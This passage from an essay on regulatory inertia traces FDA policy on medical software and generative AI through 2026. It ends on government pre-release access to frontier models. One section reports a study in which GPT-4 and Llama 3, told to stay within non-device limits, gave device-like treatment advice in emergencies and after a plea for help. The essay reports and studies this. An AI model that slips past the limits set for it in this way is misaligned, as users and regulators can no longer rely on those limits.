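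Biber and colleagues say regulators can block the newcomer, exempt it, apply the old rules or write new ones. They recommend defaulting to whichever option is neutral between established firms and newcomers. The regulator then asks whether the public interest outweighs neutrality, and finally whether anyone who relied on the old system deserves compensation. They expect neutral laws to last longer, because such laws do not depend on a particular way of organizing a business.

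This would help with one cause of outdated policy, but it leaves open whether an agency should begin with guidance or a rule. The principle also fits taxis and hotels better than medical software, which often had no established competitor. For software, the nearest equivalent would be neutrality between technologies. A rule that required every radiation machine to have the same protection against overdoses, whether the maker used circuits or code, would have stayed relevant for decades. The question about reliance is also useful for Cortez's case, but there the newcomers who had built products around an exemption would be the ones with something to lose.

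### Leaving new technology to the courts

Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, wants lawmakers to write very few rules for particular technologies. In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), he argues that the general law of negligence, fraud, contract and product liability can handle most new products, and that courts can adapt it case by case. He agrees with Cortez that guidance is a poor substitute for law because it is less transparent and less accountable. But he thinks agencies resort to guidance because rulemaking is so burdensome, so he doesn't see more rulemaking as the answer.

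He also makes the most serious objection to Cortez, that early binding law can become as badly entrenched as guidance. His example is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Congress passed in 1986 against hackers who broke into sensitive computers. Ten years later, Congress extended it to practically any machine connected to the Internet. The Act made it an offense to exceed "authorized access", and once computers became common at work, this could arguably cover an employee who checked personal email against company policy. The Supreme Court did not reject that reading until 2021, in *Van Buren v. United States*, a case about a police officer who had searched a license-plate database for private reasons.

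The example shows that a binding law can stay in force long after the conditions it was written for have gone, but it gives weak support to Dickinson's own remedy. He prefers broad standards to precise rules because courts can adapt them, yet much of the trouble with the Act came from its broad wording, which the federal appeals courts disagreed about for many years. The Court's correction took 35 years, about twice as long as the FDA's draft policy lasted. Cortez could add that a sunset clause would have made Congress reconsider the wording, although Congress revisited the Act in 1996 and broadened it.

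Dickinson wants the law to let innovation go ahead until it demonstrably causes harm, and then to respond. Cortez objects to roughly this sequence. Whether it is acceptable depends on how serious the first harms are and whether the courts can remedy them. Wansley doubts that they can for new risks. Some injuries appear years later, it can be hard to prove that the maker should have foreseen them, and a start-up may be bankrupt by the time its victims sue. But lawsuits bring out facts that firms would prefer to keep private, and much of what Leveson and Turner could reconstruct about the Therac-25 came from lawsuits.

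Dickinson's view of the FDA also differs from Cortez's. He argues that the agency is too cautious because the public blames it for approving a harmful drug but rarely notices the patients who suffer while it delays a good one. The FDA was lenient with software, but the same incentive may explain that too, since the public can't blame the agency for approving a program it never reviewed.

### Whether rulemaking is too slow

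If a rule takes years to write and the technology changes every few months, the binding action Cortez proposed may always arrive late. Dickinson calls the delay catastrophic in fields such as AI and cybersecurity. The evidence on rulemaking in general is less clear. Wansley notes that one study of the Interior Department found little sign that rulemaking had stalled, but that another scholar disputes its methods.

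Agencies can act faster by issuing an interim final rule, which binds at once, and taking comments afterwards. Between 2003 and 2010, they did this for 15% of major rules, according to government figures that Wansley cites. But an agency needs "good cause" to put off comments, and courts interpret this narrowly. The D.C. Circuit has held that a rule doesn't qualify just because it is temporary. In 1986, an agency might have had good cause to issue such a rule for a radiation machine that was killing patients, but almost certainly not for a program that recommended doses to a doctor.

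For most new products, then, Cortez's proposal in practice means a warning followed by ordinary rulemaking. If the rule will take three or four years, the agency has to start work on it at about the same time as the warning, when, according to Wu, it knows least. It can begin with a public request for information, as Brito suggested the FCC should have done, and draft the rule later.

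## From mobile apps to generative AI, 2016 to 2026

The FDA had avoided setting binding rules for medical software. Two years after Cortez's article, Congress set them by statute, and the statute mostly reduced the FDA's authority.

### The Cures Act exclusions

The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 removed five kinds of software function from the legal definition of a medical device. The first four are handling a clinic's administration, encouraging a healthy lifestyle, keeping patient records, and storing and displaying test results without interpreting them. The fifth is advising clinicians, which is excluded only if the software does not analyze medical images or signals from a diagnostic device, and its recommendations go to a health professional who can independently review the reasons for them.

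That last condition is a somewhat stricter version of the "competent human intervention" test in the FDA's 1987 draft policy, because the clinician must be able to see the reasons as well as the answer. Eleven years after the FDA withdrew the draft, Congress put the idea into a statute, which the agency has no power to repeal.

The Act does not fit Cortez's theory neatly. No software disaster prompted it. It replaced an informal policy with a binding one, as he wanted, but largely to make that policy's leniency permanent.

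The FDA still had to explain which software counted as a device, and it did so through guidance. *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2024) summarizes the September 2022 version. Software counted as a device if it gave a specific directive about diagnosis or treatment, if it advised on an emergency, or if it was intended for patients or caregivers. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed this guidance. It now uses enforcement discretion for some software that gives a clinician a single recommendation when only one option makes clinical sense. The agency revised a major software policy in a little over three years, which is much better evidence for Wu's claim that informal policies are adjustable than anything in the FDA's record before 2014.

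### Certifying firms instead of products

In 2017 the FDA began a pilot program to certify software companies. Developers revise software too often for the agency to examine every version, so it proposed to examine the developer instead. A company that showed what Commissioner Scott Gottlieb called "a culture of quality and organizational excellence" could then sell certain products after a shorter premarket review, or none. Nine companies took part, including Apple, Roche and Samsung.

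In *Digital Health and Regulatory Experimentation at the FDA* (2019), Cortez discussed the pilot alongside two other experiments. The FDA was exempting lower-risk products from premarket review and planned to rely more on data collected after sale. It also planned to let private certifiers assess companies, because it lacked the staff and expertise to examine sophisticated software in depth. Cortez, who had urged the agency for years to think more creatively, seems to have welcomed the change of attitude. But Cortez also argued that the experiments themselves needed evaluation, which is sensible given how long the FDA had kept its previous policy without evaluating it.

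In September 2022 the FDA ended the certification pilot and reported in an evaluation that it could not put the approach into practice under its existing powers, and that such a system would need new legislation. Three Democratic senators had questioned the program's legal basis in 2018. To stay within the law, the FDA had limited the pilot to a pathway for new types of device with low or moderate risk, which left it with few products to test. The plan for private certifiers also lost most of its purpose, because it largely depended on company-level review.

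Ending a pilot with a published explanation is better than never withdrawing a draft. Still, the FDA spent five years on a program it had no power to adopt, and it could have asked Congress for that power much earlier.

The shift towards later review lasted longer, although people who know the agency disagree about how far it has gone. Kim (2026) argues in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI* that the FDA has deliberately weakened premarket testing and has a poor record of monitoring products afterwards. Lenz (2026), a medical device specialist writing for the FDA Law Blog, finds in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the agency has in practice been reluctant to accept less evidence in exchange for later monitoring. They may both be right, because Lenz is discussing the more demanding review pathways, while nearly all AI devices use the lighter 510(k) procedure.

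### Change plans approved in advance

The FDA had more success with a narrower problem. A manufacturer normally needs new clearance before it makes a significant change to a device, which is impractical for an AI model that is retrained every few months. In a "predetermined change control plan", the manufacturer tells the FDA which changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what could go wrong. If the FDA accepts the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. Any other significant change still needs a new application.

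The FDA proposed this in a 2019 discussion paper. According to the law firm briefing *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Covington, 2026), the first plans appeared as early as 2020, several years before the FDA finished its guidance or Congress authorized them, which it did in December 2022.

This is the closest the FDA has come to the sequence Cortez recommends, with a tentative proposal becoming law in under four years and no disaster along the way. But change plans save manufacturers time and money, so the industry had good reason to want them in statute. The Cures Act exclusions also reduced the burden on firms. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that informal policies become binding more easily when the regulated companies benefit.

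### Where language models fit badly

Both laws assume that a product has a fairly specific use. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will answer questions about almost anything, so the same product can serve as an unregulated reference tool in one conversation and give emergency treatment advice in the next.

In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2025), Weissman and colleagues tested whether instructions could keep such a model from producing output like that of a regulated medical device. The 2024 preprint gives the design and numbers. The researchers told the May 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3 that they were decision-support tools without FDA authorization, and instructed them to follow the criteria for software that is not a device, which the prompt listed. They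 then asked each model about preventive care, then about an emergency such as a stroke or an opioid overdose, and finally sent a plea for help from an intern who did not know what to do. They repeated these requests five times for each of five medical specialties, which gave 25 answers per model for each type of request.

Both models stayed within the criteria in their final answers about preventive care. In the emergencies, GPT-4 gave device-like advice in all of its answers and Llama 3 in 52%. After the intern's plea, GPT-4 did so in 80% of its answers and Llama 3 in 36%.

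The models are old, and the researchers tested only one basic prompt, so these percentages are weak evidence about products on sale in 2026. Breaking the rule was also often the better response, since a model that recognizes an overdose should probably suggest naloxone. The preprint describes all the suggestions as clinically appropriate, but its examples include Llama 3 recommending aspirin for an overdose and for a severe allergic reaction. The more lasting finding is that a developer cannot assume a general model will stay within a legal category just because the prompt describes it.

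Companies can also use marketing to try to keep a product from being classed as a medical device. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, saying it could use people's health records but was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". In the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue that this disclaimer should not settle whether the product is a medical device, because the FDA can also consider its design and how customers use it. They are right that the FDA can look beyond advertising, but they also treat missing safeguards as proof of what OpenAI intended. By that reasoning, many general chatbots would be medical devices too.

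### The 2026 discussion paper

By September 2026 the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that used generative AI, according to MedTech Dive. But it had let some generative AI products into a pilot called TEMPO, which exempts participants from premarket authorization while they collect patient data. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioral therapy by telephone through an AI voice agent. Morgan Lewis' *New FDA Digital Health Pilot, Same FDA Enforcement Discretion* (2025) notes that the pilot again relies on enforcement discretion.

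On August 18, 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The FDA stated that the paper was not draft guidance, which many companies had expected, and that it changed no policy and did not consider whether the agency had the legal authority for the ideas in it. After the certification pilot, it is surprising that the FDA left the question of authority for later.

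The paper proposes assessing the risk of a generative function along two axes, what the software does and how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong answer. The first axis has four levels: the software gives information without directing anyone, directs a person to act, acts under a clinician's supervision, or acts entirely by itself.

The axes help with a case that Cortez could not classify under the FDA's earlier app guidance, an app that tells parents whether to take a child to the emergency room. The app directs action, and wrongly telling parents to stay home could have severe consequences, so it would rank fairly high on both axes. But its maker still would not know what to do next because, as Covington notes, the FDA did not explain how much testing each part of the grid would require, how the grid relates to the three existing risk classes for devices, or whether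 a given function is a device.

The FDA ranks supervised software below software that acts alone, and so relies on clinicians to catch mistakes, as it did in 1987. How often clinicians catch them probably depends on how many outputs they must check and how often the software is right.

For premarket review, the FDA is considering what it calls a competency-based approach, modeled on how doctors qualify. A generative device can face more inputs than anyone could test, so the manufacturer would first test it on standard sets of questions and cases. The manufacturer would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, for example by running the software alongside normal care without letting it affect patients. The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale if the manufacturer monitored the product closely afterwards.

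Many of these devices will use a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that another company built. The device maker may know little about how that model works, and the model's developer may not want to reveal the details to a customer. The FDA therefore proposes confidential "master files". The developer would voluntarily send information directly to the agency and could authorize device makers to refer to it in their applications. MedTech Dive compares this with a supplier of drug capsules, which can tell the FDA how it makes them without telling the drug company. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) adds that filing would not authorize the model for any medical use, and that the device maker would still have to prove that its own product is safe and effective.

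This seems a reasonable answer to the secrecy problem, but developers that earn little from medicine have little reason to file. A file also describes a model at one moment, and the developer may later change it. The FDA asks how device makers could detect and respond to such updates, and suggests contracts and technical controls. A small device company may lack the bargaining power to get such a contract from a large AI developer.

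### What the comments disputed

The FDA had received more than 500 comments by November, according to *GenAI* (2026), an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. One point of dispute was who should be responsible for the devices. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing hospitals and doctors want technology companies to answer for safety and performance, because the makers are best placed to evaluate their tools. The groups stand to benefit from this arrangement, but a single clinic probably could not detect a drop of a few percentage points in a model's accuracy.

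The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), whose members include device makers and AI developers, supports using the two axes to guide how much evidence a company should provide, but opposes using them as an unofficial classification system that decides which type of review a product needs. It also wants objective criteria for placing a product on each axis, and it warns that abrupt boundaries would lead companies to base their designs on the categories instead of the risk. These requests partly conflict, because objective criteria create boundaries.

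The Chamber also objects to presuming that software for patients is riskier than software for clinicians. It would judge risk by what happens between the software's output and any medical decision, including whether a qualified person reviews the output. It rightly points out that software can do harm by sending too many people to the emergency room, as well as too few. For premarket review, it wants software tested on specific tasks instead of "competency", a word it thinks implies humanlike ability.

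People had already disagreed about monitoring after sale in earlier consultations. MedTech Dive reported that AdvaMed, the device industry's main lobby group, told the FDA that existing quality rules were enough and that prescriptive new requirements could harm patients and innovation. In a separate consultation, AdvaMed was satisfied with the FDA's existing powers, while the American College of Radiology wanted the review pathways updated (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*). Patient advocates and academics whom MedTech Dive interviewed about the 2026 paper favored more monitoring and also worried about commercial chatbots, which the FDA does not currently review.

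### Which steps bind anyone

Of the measures adopted since 2016, the Cures Act and the 2022 law on change plans bind both the FDA and companies. A clearance binds the company that receives it, and when the FDA authorizes a new type of device, it can set requirements for later products of that type. The FDA also replaced its manufacturing rules through ordinary rulemaking, but those rules cover every device from scalpels to software. The decision-support guidance binds no company, TEMPO is voluntary, and the discussion paper sets out no policy for companies to follow.

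The FDA has no binding rule written for generative AI, and Covington expects that even formal guidance could take months or years. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, says companies are concentrating on administrative tools that avoid FDA review because "no one really wants to be the guinea pig". Meanwhile, people use general chatbots for medical advice. If this continues, the more cautious developers will stay out of medicine while the products with the least oversight become normal, which is close to the weak default that Cortez warned about in 2014. It is still early, though, and a request for comments is the kind of fact-finding that Brito wanted agencies to do before they issue threats.

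### Doctor, product or neither

Cortez returned to the subject in 2026 with an article on language models that diagnose and treat patients. He observes that experts have produced hundreds of recommended standards, such as transparency and safety, but have written much less about how to turn them into law. He would treat a model partly as a new medical professional, who must meet minimum standards of competence and responsibility, and partly as a product with measurable standards of safety and performance. Payment rules and legal liability would give developers a reason to comply.

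Medical exams test a sample of what a doctor knows and leave the rest to general human judgment. That is risky with software that can pass the exam and then fail on an oddly worded question. Product testing can check for such failures directly. But only professional regulation covers knowing when to refer a patient to someone else, which is hard to express as an error rate. The analogy to doctors fails on punishment, since a model has no license or savings to lose. The law would still have to decide whether to hold the developer, the device maker or the hospital responsible, which is the dispute in the FDA's comments.

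Kim thinks the trouble started much earlier, when the FDA decided in the 1980s to treat software as a medical device. He compares this to classifying a method of peeling potatoes as a kitchen appliance. Vincent Brannigan, then a professor at the University of Maryland, had similarly complained to Congress in 1986 that FDA staff seemed to regard software as "some kind of new bedpan". In Kim's view, the FDA then repeated the error by treating AI as ordinary software, although a trained model consists of statistical relationships instead of written instructions.

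His strongest evidence is the share of AI devices authorized through the 510(k) pathway. The FDA authorized 18 AI devices in 2016 and 235 in 2024, and 96% of the total came through 510(k), while his figures imply a share of roughly 80% for devices in general. The pathway lets a manufacturer bring a new AI system to market by comparing it with an older product that worked quite differently, much as AECL did with the Therac-25.

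This shows that 510(k) is a poor test for AI, but it doesn't show that the word "device" is the cause. Congress could require better evidence for AI devices while still calling them devices. Kim's alternatives are to regulate medical AI as a drug, which is a stranger category for software than a device, or to create a new FDA center for it. The broad definition of a device also gave the FDA authority over medical software when no other law did. Without that definition, the agency might have had to wait decades for Congress to grant it that authority.

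Kim's history adds to Cortez's argument by showing that a tentative document can have lasting effects through its basic categories, even after the agency has withdrawn its specific policies. The 1987 draft was the FDA's first official statement that some standalone software was a device. The agency abandoned the draft, but the classification survived, and Congress built on it in 2016 by excluding only some functions.

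### Early access to frontier models

Cortez's theory can also be applied, with some strain, to the most capable general-purpose AI models, though he does not apply it to them himself. In June 2026 a presidential executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the US government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, the maker of Claude, to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

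The framework resembles an agency threat, because when the government asks developers to cooperate, they know what happened to Anthropic. The industry clearly meets Wu's condition of high uncertainty. Export controls also look like a case of regulatory disruption, because Congress designed them mainly for goods and technology going abroad, not for deciding when a company may release a model to the public at home.

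The case differs from the FDA's software policy. Cortez worried that threats would leave the public with weak regulation, but here the government had enough power to remove a company's best products for nearly three weeks. The more likely problem is the one Brito described, that companies must guess what officials want. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether the early testing finds real dangers or whether the government treats competing developers alike.

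Inertia could still set in, because the arrangement leaves officials free to decide each case as they like and spares them from defending a rule in court. Cortez's remedy would be to publish binding requirements soon. That would probably require an act of Congress, since an executive order cannot create new licensing powers and courts are now less willing to let agencies find such powers in old statutes. Six months is too soon to call the framework entrenched, since even the FCC took years to turn its threats into rules.
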